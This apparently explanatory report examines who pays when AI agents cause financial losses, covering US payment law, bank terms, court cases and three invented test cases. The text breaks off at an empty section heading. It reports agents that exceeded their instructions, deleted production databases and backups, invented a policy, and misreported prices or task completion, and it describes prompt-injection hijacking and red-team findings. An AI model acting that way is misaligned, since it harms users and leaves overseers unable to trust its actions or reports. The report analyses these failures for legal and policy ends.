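# Allocating Losses and Compensating Victims When AI Agents Cause Financial Harm

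## What losses can an AI agent cause, and who could be made to pay?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as payments or trades, without a person approving each one. For example, it can book a flight and charge the user's card, rather than just telling the user which flight is cheapest, as a chatbot would. OpenAI made one of the first agents available to paying customers in early 2025. By mid-2026, according to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), agents built on language models routinely held and moved real money in public markets.

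AI agents sometimes lose money that nobody meant to risk. The loss stays with whoever lost the money unless a rule or contract shifts it. Liability rules shift it by letting the victim sue whoever caused it. Insurers and industry pools spread it over many payers who contribute in advance. No-fault funds, such as the one the United States runs for vaccine injuries, use a levy to pay victims regardless of who was to blame. Projects in decentralised finance (DeFi), which offers lending, trading and other services run by programs on a blockchain, have improvised their own ways of repaying people after thefts and failures.

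### The parties

Researchers define "agent" in slightly different ways. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, use the word for a system built on a language model that can plan and act towards a goal over many steps. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a policy report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, stresses how little direct supervision the system needs. What matters for financial losses is that no person approves the specific payment when it goes out, though someone earlier approved something broader.

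An AI agent cannot bear legal responsibility under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Any compensation for the losses it causes therefore has to come from a person or company connected to it.

The developer builds the AI model or the agent product, and these are often two separate companies. The deployer is a business that uses an agent in its own operations or services. The user gives an agent a task and access to accounts or cards. A bank or card network moves the money and can sometimes reverse the payment. The merchant takes the order and has often shipped the goods before anyone complains. A third party is someone who loses money through an agent they neither used nor agreed to deal with.

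One person or firm can hold several of these roles, and even when the roles are separate it can be hard to tell who caused a bad payment. Shapira and colleagues point out that both the provider of the underlying model and the owner who sets the agent up shape its behaviour, the provider through training and system-level limits and the owner through instruction files and permissions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, records the information that each participant in a disputed transaction received, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) judges it no help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. That seems right, because a perfect record of an order would prove that the agent placed it without showing whether the user wanted it.

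### How the losses arise

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post reporter, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it into his grocery accounts, which had his credit cards saved. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. A $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and other charges brought the bill to $31.43, which Operator wrongly reported as $19.68. Fowler, whose article the NZ Herald reprinted, learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone.

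This is the simplest kind of loss, a purchase beyond the user's instructions, but even here the blame is not entirely clear. OpenAI required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, and it admitted that the agent had fallen short of that safeguard. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes an agent that hands control back to the user when it gets stuck, but this doesn't protect the user when the agent fails without getting stuck. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists Instacart beside OpenAI among the alleged developers and deployers, though Instacart seems only to have filled an order. Fowler received a dozen eggs, so his real loss was somewhat under $31.43. His bank might not have refunded him, because banks treat a purchase by an agent the customer authorised as the customer's responsibility, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You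 Don't Want?*.

Payments to the wrong party, or in the wrong amount, can be much larger, and on a blockchain no bank can reverse them. In February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, a crypto trading bot created by the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, sent its entire holding of a memecoin (a token whose price depends mostly on its popularity online) to a stranger on X who had asked for a small donation. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, values the tokens at $441,000. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) values them at roughly $250,000 and reports that the bot sent 1,000 times the intended number. On either valuation, the intended gift was worth a few hundred dollars.

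Anyone compensating Pash in full would first have to choose between those two figures. The accounts also differ on the cause, which the OECD's entry gives as a misreading of the request and Sikder gives as a software bug. Under a fault-based rule, that difference could determine who pays.

Agents also cause losses by making false statements that others rely on. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, recounts how Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco startup, asked his agent one evening in January 2026 to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated by text message with a businessman in Switzerland and, against its instructions, agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He ended up paying about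 $4,600 just to attend. Heyneman bore the loss, but the people who received the promise had no way of knowing he didn't have the money. If they had spent $31,000 relying on it, they would have been the ones seeking compensation.

Companies' own customer service agents make the same sort of mistake. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, told customers about a nonexistent security policy that allowed only one device per subscription. Customers cancelled in large numbers, and Cursor apologised and issued refunds, though Haykel gives no total. By contrast, an Air Canada passenger who had bought full-price tickets on a chatbot's bad advice had to go to a tribunal. More worryingly, in several cases in Shapira and colleagues' experiments, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed that it was not. If the task is a payment, someone relying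 on that report may ship goods that haven't been paid for.

Those experiments bear most directly on agents that an attacker hijacks. Shapira and colleagues gave a handful of agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the power to run commands on their own machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and fell for impersonations of the owner. They also resisted some attacks, including a request to help forge emails. The agents ran on models from early 2026, and the researchers were looking for individual examples of failure, so the study can't show how often the agents people use now fail. No money was at stake in the experiments, but hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, according to The Record's *FBI blames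 N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that November that Binance's own investigation described the hijacking of an AI tool as one of the hackers' steps. The thief is the obvious person to pay for a loss like this but can seldom be made to.

Some losses involve no payment. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software that rental businesses use to manage their operations. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also hurt PocketOS's customers. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* identifies four companies involved: Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor supplied the agent, PocketOS deployed it, and the cloud provider Railway carried out the deletion on a single call.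 The customers who lost a day's work had chosen PocketOS but probably had no say in its use of the agent.

Calleam's *AI Agents*, an entry in a catalogue of failed projects, lists the cost of the accident as not disclosed. There is also no figure for a similar accident in July 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). A receipt shows the cost of a wrong purchase, but the cost of lost data is made up of staff time and missed business, and the victim has to prove each part.

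Losses from bad trades can be calculated exactly, but it is hard to decide which of them anyone should compensate. In autumn 2025, a contest called Alpha Arena gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade crypto for just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that ChatGPT lost $6,267, Gemini $5,671, Grok $4,531 and Claude Sonnet $3,081, close to half of the four models' combined starting money. The other two models made money. Such losses can occur without any malfunction. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* follows a larger group of user-created agents from June to August 2026, most of them trading with pretend money at live prices. That group also lost money and did worse than a benchmark of ordinary retail traders.

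People who hand savings to a trading agent have accepted some risk of loss. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes an earlier deployment with real funds, whose participants knew that it was experimental and that they could lose their money. They presumably had not accepted the risk of a malfunctioning agent. A scheme that covers trading therefore has to distinguish malfunctions from bad bets, often from the trades alone. In that deployment, 3,505 agents running on the same model each managed a separate pot of users' money, and all traded the same 12 tokens for 21 days. This setup makes correlated losses more likely, meaning losses that hit many people at once because they share a cause. The paper tracked cascades and herding among the agents but did not run a controlled test of what caused them.

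### What a compensation scheme is for

A compensation scheme has to get money to victims and give whoever could have prevented the loss a reason to prevent the next one. It should also be cheap to run, because money spent on lawyers and investigators doesn't reach victims. Haykel sorts the policy options roughly along these lines. Liability is a "stick" that both deters harm and repays victims. A no-fault fund is a "net" that pays quickly, without anyone having to be found at fault. The "carrot" offers immunity to companies that accept outside audits and disclose how they work. It may prevent harm, but it doesn't compensate victims on its own.

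These aims conflict. Investigating who was at fault for Fowler's eggs would have cost more than the eggs. Skipping the inquiry saves that money, but if the payer then charges everyone alike, a careless company pays no more than a careful one. Compensating victims only when someone was careless leaves other victims with nothing. Haykel notes that agents can cause harm even without grossly negligent design, and the victims of a reasonably careful company's agent lose just as much as the victims of a careless company's agent.

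Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else will pay for the loss. A user whose bank refunds every mistaken purchase has little reason to cap the agent's spending, and the same goes for a deployer whose insurer never raises the premium.

A person or company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Its victims collect only part of what a court awards. They are also more likely to be harmed in the first place, because it has less reason to be careful when it can't lose more than it owns.

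Recourse is the right of whoever paid the victim to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. It lets a bank, insurer or fund pay first and argue about blame afterwards, so that the careless party can still be made to bear the loss. It is worthless against a judgment-proof party or a thief who cannot be found.

### Three test cases

The following cases are invented, and each puts the strain in a different place.

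In Case 1, the unwanted purchase, a user gives a shopping agent a task and access to a saved card, and the agent buys a $900 item the user did not want. Nobody stole the card, and the merchant shipped what the order specified. The loss is large enough to matter to the user but too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The user authorised the agent to do something, but not to buy this item.

In Case 2, the false confirmation, a small firm has an agent handle messages with its suppliers. The agent wrongly confirms a payment, a supplier ships $180,000 of goods relying on that message, and the firm goes bankrupt. The supplier neither used the agent nor agreed to deal with one. The firm that deployed the agent is the most obvious party to sue, but its bankruptcy leaves it judgment-proof. Because the goods arrived intact, the supplier's loss is also a pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does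 not follow from injury to a person or damage to property.

In Case 3, a developer sends out a faulty update, and the trading agents of 20,000 users sell at bad prices. Each user loses $2,000, for a total of $40 million, but the developer has only $10 million. If it paid all of that to the users, and distributing the money cost nothing, each would get $500. The buyers on the other side of those trades got a bargain but did nothing wrong.

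## Who bears the loss today when an agent makes a bad payment?

In the United States, the user bears most of these losses, at least when the agent has simply made a mistake. Separate laws govern consumer bank accounts, credit cards and business accounts, so who bears the loss depends on which one the money came from. Lawmakers wrote these laws for human payers and thieves, so how they apply to AI agents is still partly uncertain.

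### Consumer bank accounts

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers money that leaves a consumer's bank account electronically, whether by debit card, cash machine, app or website. Regulation E sets the detailed rules for implementing it. Both depend heavily on whether a transfer is "unauthorized", meaning that someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

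The law caps a consumer's losses from unauthorized transfers, and the cap rises the longer the consumer waits to report them. Suppose a thief steals a debit card and drains an account over several months. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft loses no more than $50. One who waits longer can lose up to $500. One who still hasn't reported the transfers 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing them can lose everything the thief takes from then on.

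A customer who wrote the PIN on the card gets the same liability limits as one who memorised it. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer. It normally has ten business days to investigate, and if it needs longer, it has to return the money provisionally. The United States therefore already has something close to a no-fault scheme for ordinary theft, paid for by the banks.

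The scheme does not cover transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or password, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. The official commentary on Regulation E applies this exception even when the person exceeds what the consumer allowed. If a woman lends her nephew her debit card to withdraw $40 and he withdraws $400, she bears the whole $400. If he had robbed her of the card or tricked her into handing it over, the exception would not apply.

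### Is an agent someone the customer let in?

The banks liken a user who gives an agent a password to the woman with the nephew. No regulator or court has yet decided whether the exception applies to AI agents, according to *Bankerna*, a report by Colliander (2026) for the Swedish news site Realtid.

The exception covers transfers by a "person" to whom the user gave access. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court might treat the agent as a tool, like a web browser, in which case the user initiated the transfer. Or it might look to the company that runs the agent, in which case the exception applies because the user gave that company access. Either way, the user bears the loss from an ordinary mistake.

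In Case 1, where the shopping agent bought an unwanted $900 item, the bank can also argue that the user benefited because the item arrived. If the money came out of a bank account, the user most likely bears the $900 loss, less any refund for returning the item.

Who bears the loss is less clear when an attacker hijacks the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that make it send the user's money to the attacker. The attacker is a person who had no authority to make the transfer, and the user got no benefit from it. In its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau treated transfers as unauthorized when a fraudster had tricked the customer into sharing account details. The bank would reply that the attacker never had the password and that the customer had let the agent use it. The customer's argument seems stronger, since the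 Act puts losses from theft on the bank even when the customer was careless. But a court could treat a deceived agent like a customer whom a fraudster persuaded to send the money, and US law gives such customers much less protection. The UK, by contrast, makes banks reimburse most such victims.

Regulation E may also apply to the company behind the agent. It imposes the same duties on a bank and on any other firm that issues a means of access to a consumer's account and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A company whose agent pays bills out of its users' accounts arguably does both. The company would then have to investigate and refund unauthorized transfers, but this would not help a user whose agent had made an ordinary mistake.

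The Act does not help the victims in the other two test cases. The supplier in Case 2, who shipped $180,000 of goods on a false confirmation, never received a payment that anyone could reverse. The Act also excludes most transfers made to buy or sell securities, so it would not help traders like those in Case 3 if their agents had been trading shares.

### Credit cards and business accounts

The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, without the rising scale that applies to debit cards. But the limit doesn't cover use by someone with "apparent authority", meaning authority that the cardholder's own conduct would lead others to assume. A user who saves a card with an agent and asks the agent to shop creates that impression, so the $50 limit probably doesn't help the user in Case 1 either.

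Credit cards still protect the user better in practice than debit cards. A credit card user can withhold a disputed amount while the card issuer investigates, whereas a debit card user has already lost the money and must try to recover it. Cardholders can also dispute a charge even without theft, for example because the goods never came or were not what the merchant promised. Under the card networks' rules, the issuer then takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which is called a chargeback. The merchant can contest it with evidence such as order and delivery records, and the network decides if neither side concedes.

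Chargebacks work well if an agent orders from a fraudulent shop, but badly in Case 1, because the merchant can prove it shipped exactly what the order specified. The user's best hope is the merchant's returns policy, or perhaps refusing the parcel at the door. Wells Fargo promises that customers will pay nothing for unauthorized debit or credit card transactions they report promptly. This is more generous than the law requires but, like the law, covers only unauthorized transactions.

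If the issuer sides with the user anyway, the merchant usually pays, though it did nothing wrong. Merchants can avoid this loss by refusing agents' orders. Amazon has blocked purchases through Muse, Meta's personal agent, and United Airlines plans to limit ticket purchases by AI, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Both companies may also have had commercial reasons.

The consumer limits do not apply to business accounts, so the owner of a small business has less protection when an agent pays suppliers from the firm's account than when it pays household bills from a personal one. State law, mainly Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, governs transfers from business accounts. The firm and its bank agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. If the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment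 counts as the firm's own, even if nobody at the firm authorised it. To avoid the loss, the firm must prove that the order came from someone whom it had not entrusted with payments or the security procedure and who did not get the credentials from a source it controlled. A firm that gave its agent the credentials is very unlikely to be able to prove that.

### The banks' new terms

Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and within weeks the largest US banks began restricting outside agents. In a television interview on October 14, Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments they authorised. On its quarterly results call, JPMorgan Chase announced that it was blocking outside agents, citing the risk of thousands of "rogue agents". Citi said outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions,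 though some data-sharing services keep read-only access. Albu (2026) reports all three announcements in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, published in the trade publication The Paypers.

Forbidding access did not keep agents out of bank accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, published on October 23, describes big banks finding unvetted agents operating in customers' accounts. In many cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, against the bank's terms.

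Colliander reports that the banks then made customers responsible for the losses such agents might cause. On October 27 JPMorgan changed its terms so that customers who give an outside AI access take on all the risks and losses, even when the agent does something they did not intend. Citi followed in mid-November with terms that make customers bear the damage even if the AI tool leaks their login details or hackers break into it. PNC changed its terms the same week, and Citizens sent its customers a similar message by email.

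Wells Fargo's terms, in force since November 24, have drawn the most attention. The bank's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), states that requests sent through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself uses stronger wording. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a new section that treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank does not screen what agents do, and the customer bears the risk even if someone has manipulated the agent's inputs. The definition of an agent is broad enough to include a scheduled bookkeeping script.

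This extends a rule that the bank already applied to people. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that took effect in May 2026, covered relatives, employees and others to whom a customer had given access. It treated their transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", as authorised by the customer unless the law prohibited it. The customer remained responsible until the bank had been told that the access was over and had a reasonable chance to act.

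Wells Fargo now requires customers to withdraw an agent's permission in good time, save proof that they did so, and produce it if the bank asks. A spokesperson told the trade newspaper American Banker that customers can give and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank cannot always see it happen. This is a fair point, and the Regulation E exception also makes the customer responsible until the bank is told otherwise. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked American Banker what happens if the customer can prove that the agent was told to stop but carried on. Under Regulation E, the answer probably depends on whether the customer had also told the bank.

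It is hard to say how many people the new terms affect. Colliander cites Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, whose data show that most people don't know what agents are. But CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. Both can be true, since 10 million is under 3% of the two countries' population. It's possible that few of those users have connected a bank account.

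### Can the banks enforce them?

Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms can shift these losses to customers with consumer accounts only in part. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. In 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this rule in guidance that banks could not rely on a very similar clause, which withdrew protection from customers who had shared their account details with a third party. Both banks acknowledge in their terms that the terms apply only as far as the law allows.

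The terms therefore matter mainly where the law does not already protect the customer, as with ordinary mistakes and business accounts. Citi's clause on hacked tools looks the most vulnerable, because the Act was written to cover theft by a stranger.

An unenforceable clause can still save a bank money, because some customers will read it and not complain. Wells Fargo's agreement also sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions, in which many customers with small claims sue together. Few people would go to arbitration alone over $900, so a court might never review a clause it would strike down.

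Albu reports that federal officials privately welcomed the banks' restrictions in October, but thought the law might need clarifying on how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when it goes wrong. The federal banking agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance all year, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. State attorneys general were urging Congress to take the opposite approach.

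California has gone furthest, and in December it was examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The state was already trying to fill the gap left by the federal government's retreat from consumer finance, an effort that PYMNTS's *California Moves Into Federal Consumer Protection Void Under Chopra* (2026) links to Rohit Chopra, a former director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all run their main banks under national charters, which limits what a state regulator can require of them. A court may decide the question before regulators do. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents' payments to test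 the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### The arguments over who should pay

Banks mainly argue that they can't tell a good instruction from a bad one. At a banking conference in November, panellists discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The bank didn't build the agent, choose it or write its instructions. Refunding every mistake would also create moral hazard, and some users would disown purchases they had wanted. Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for accidents. In remarks reported by The Korea Daily, he compared technology companies handling people's money to children with a new toy.

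The banks could also lose money to agents that make no mistakes, because an agent could move a customer's idle cash every night to whichever account paid the most. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which says JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Blocking agents altogether makes more sense for a bank worried about its deposits than for one worried only about liability, which could allow small payments under a daily cap. Citi's new terms do not apply to its own AI agents, which suggests that its objection depends partly on whose agent it is.

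Customers may therefore find it hard to trust a bank's safety warnings, though the banks could still be right about liability.

The argument for protecting consumers begins with their limited control over what agents do. Kacy Kim, a marketing scholar at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals rather than each click. A rule that treats every click as the customer's own decision assumes control that agents are designed to remove. Users can't inspect or repair an agent, and most have no way to judge how likely it is to fail. Regulation E protects even careless customers because the bank is better placed to prevent theft and to spread its cost. The same reasoning would make a company pay for an agent's mistakes, but the case for choosing the developer is at least as strong as the case for choosing the bank.

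AI companies have tended to describe their agents as extensions of the user. When Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop its assistant from shopping on Amazon's site, Perplexity replied in *Bullying Is Not Innovation* (2025) that such an assistant has the same permissions as the user and acts only on the user's behalf. OpenAI made a similar claim in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), which introduced purchases inside the chatbot. The merchant handled the order, payment and returns, while ChatGPT passed information between the user and the merchant as the user's agent. This is a good argument for letting agents shop on merchants' sites, but it works against users when it is used to support Wells Fargo's terms, since an agent with all of the user's permissions looks a lot like the user.

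Users can recover little under the companies' contracts. OpenAI's general terms of use from December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees, and Meta's general terms have contained a similar cap. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, became available to subscribers paying $20 a month in December 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). If the same cap applies to Dots, a subscriber in Case 1 could recover at most $240 of the $900, and only after showing that OpenAI was liable. The main protection developers have offered is to ask for confirmation before a purchase, but that safeguard failed when OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, bought eggs for a reporter.

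Card companies have more reason to be generous. They earn a fee whenever a cardholder spends, including through an agent, whereas an agent with access to a deposit account may move the balance elsewhere. American Express offers its cardholders protection for purchases by agents. Mastercard and Visa announced in April 2025 that they would issue agents with tokens, credentials that stand in for the card number. An issuer can recognise a token, limit what it may buy and cancel it without cancelling the card. This would solve Wells Fargo's problem with revocation for card payments, since the issuer would know when the agent's permission had ended. Nothing similar exists for an agent that logs in to a bank's website with its user's password.

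### Recording what the user approved

Google's Agent Payments Protocol is the most developed attempt to show a bank what the user agreed to. Google published it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 other companies. It relies on "mandates", cryptographically signed records that nobody can alter without detection.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a folding bicycle costing less than $1,000. In the version published in 2025, the agent turned this request into an intent mandate, which listed the conditions of the purchase, and the user signed it. If the user was present when the agent found a bicycle, the user also signed a cart mandate, which fixed the exact item and price. If the user was away, the agent could buy anything that met the conditions. The card network and the issuer received a separate payment mandate, which showed that an agent was involved and whether the user had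 been there to approve the purchase.

This would let the bank settle some disputes within minutes and without a lawyer. If the agent paid $1,200, anyone could see that it had gone over the limit, and the user should not have to pay. If the user signed for that exact bicycle at that exact price, the user has little to complain about.

Case 1 is harder because a purchase can meet every condition the user signed and still not be what the user wanted. Suppose the agent buys a child's folding bicycle for $900. The mandate would prove that the user had authorised a folding bicycle for under $1,000, which would support the bank and the merchant. Without a written record, the user could at least dispute what the instructions had been.

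A hijacked agent can also stay within the mandate's conditions. An attacker might plant text on a web page that steers the agent to a shop selling a $40 bicycle for $999, and every signature would be valid. The agent may also have misunderstood the request when it drafted the mandate, and a user who signs several mandates a day will probably stop reading them closely. The protocol does not cover an agent that uses a saved password instead.

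Even a perfect record would not determine who pays. When the record shows that the agent broke its instructions, the user's bank, the merchant and the company behind the agent may each say that one of the others should bear the cost, and a contract, a network rule or a law is needed to settle the dispute. Users can protect themselves by signing narrower mandates that specify the size, the brand and the seller, but each extra condition takes time to write, and a user who specifies everything has done most of the work the agent was meant to do.

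## Can a victim recover the money in court?

A victim has the best chance in court against a solvent business they dealt with directly, such as an airline whose chatbot gave them wrong information. Recovering money from the developer is much harder, especially for a third party, because courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses to someone who had no contract with the defendant. Judges have hardly begun to apply these rules to AI agents. A 2026 Solicitors Journal survey of several countries found no ruling directly on point, so lawyers have to reason from cases about people and simpler machines.

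### Contracts and disclaimers

Contract law suits financial losses well because courts routinely award lost money and the victim has to prove only that the other side broke a promise, not that it was careless. But the developer writes the contract, which usually promises little about what the agent will do and caps the damages, so the user in Case 1 might recover at most $240 of the $900.

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's technology regulator, collects the views of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials. They worried that every company in the supply chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving all the risk with the end user, who is often the least able to understand it.

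The law limits disclaimers. Courts in Singapore and the UK refuse to enforce many unreasonable ones. California law voids terms that excuse fraud or deliberate injury, and many US courts will not let a company excuse its own gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. One wrong purchase is unlikely to count as gross negligence, but a developer that kept an agent running after thousands of complaints about the same error might lose the protection of its liability cap.

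Under the rule of privity, a contract generally gives rights only to its parties, so the supplier in Case 2 can't enforce any promise the developer made to the bankrupt firm. The firm and the developer also can't sign away the supplier's rights by agreeing between themselves. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz makes this point about consumers in an analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

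A user might instead try to undo the transaction. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led a program run by the trading firm B2C2 to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the trades were binding. A court will undo a contract over one side's mistake only if the other side knew of it. Because programs had made these trades, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the software. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the mistake.

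Under the majority's approach, the users in Case 3 could not recover their money from the buyers unless the buyers, or whoever programmed their software, had known of the mistake. IMDA's group doubted that this approach fits AI agents well, since their programmers may never have contemplated the trades the agents make. The dissenting judge's test would help users more, but it would make trades less certain, because traders could not rely on a bargain until they knew whether a court would think it too good.

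The user in Case 1 faces a similar problem with the merchant. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises contracts that machines make without anyone reviewing them. The act lets a person cancel a mistaken order placed with an automated system that gave no chance to correct the error. But most online shops show a confirmation page, which an agent can click through in a moment.

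### Agency law and the Air Canada case

Under agency law, a business has to honour what its human representatives do within their authority. Software is not a legal person, so it can't be a representative in the strict sense. In a non-binding statement on English law in July 2026, the judge-led UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system in the way an employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). A court can still hold the deployer liable by treating the AI agent's words as the deployer's own.

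The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia did this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy required him to apply before travelling, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about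 C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but the reasoning carries over easily to Case 2. The firm put an agent in charge of its messages to suppliers, so it should answer for a false confirmation. However, the firm is bankrupt. US bankruptcy law ranks debts for goods the firm received in the 20 days before it filed ahead of most other unsecured debts. A supplier whose goods arrived earlier joins the ordinary creditors, who often recover very little.

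Agency law is harder to apply when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a Davos sponsorship, and in *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) considers the main question to be whether anyone had presented it to Heyneman for approval. That test divides responsibility fairly between Heyneman and the developer. The Swiss businessman on the other side of the deal could reply that he had no way to see the instructions and that Heyneman had let the agent negotiate. This argument from apparent authority would put the loss on Heyneman first.

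A court has also allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, a maker of HR software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers that used it. The ruling may not help victims of financial losses hold developers liable, because US employment discrimination law expressly covers an employer's agents.

### Negligence and lost money

A victim who has no contract with the defendant usually sues for negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a foreseeable loss. A driver owes this duty to everyone on the road, but courts are much less willing to impose it when the victim has lost only money.

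In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable and shut down a steel factory. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It refused £1,767 for lost profit on four more batches that the factory could not make while the power was off. The same careless act caused all three losses, but the last was pure economic loss because it did not follow from damage to the factory's property.

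Courts draw this line mainly because financial losses spread. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak forced thousands of nearby households to move out. If those businesses could sue, so could their suppliers and their suppliers' employees, with no obvious stopping point. Judges also prefer businesses to allocate such risks by contract. Finally, one person's financial loss is often another's gain, as with the buyers who got a bargain in Case 3.

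AI agents raise the courts' concern about losses that spread too widely. Millions of people may use an agent to deal with strangers, any of whom could lose money, and the developer has no contract with those strangers and no way to know who they are. This reasoning is weaker in Case 2, where the agent sent a specific message to a single supplier and the loss was $180,000, the price of one shipment. A rule meant to prevent unlimited liability would then block a claim for a fixed amount.

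The main exception covers careless statements. In the US, a business that carelessly gives false information to guide other people's transactions can owe damages to the limited group it meant to guide. Moffatt won under a similar Canadian rule. The supplier could use this exception against the firm. If the supplier also sued the developer, the developer would reply that it supplied software and the firm made the statement. The supplier's best answer is that the developer built the agent to send such messages. No court seems to have decided this yet.

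English law works similarly. Under the UK taskforce's draft statement, one party could recover economic losses from another only if they had a "special relationship", according to Pinsent Masons. The draft used a loss-making trade to illustrate the difference from physical harm, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. Singapore has no separate bar for economic loss, and its courts ask in every case whether the parties were close enough for a duty to arise. That may not help victims much, because IMDA's group thought a provider's link to the strangers its agent harms might be too distant, since otherwise the provider would owe a duty to the whole world.

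### Proving carelessness

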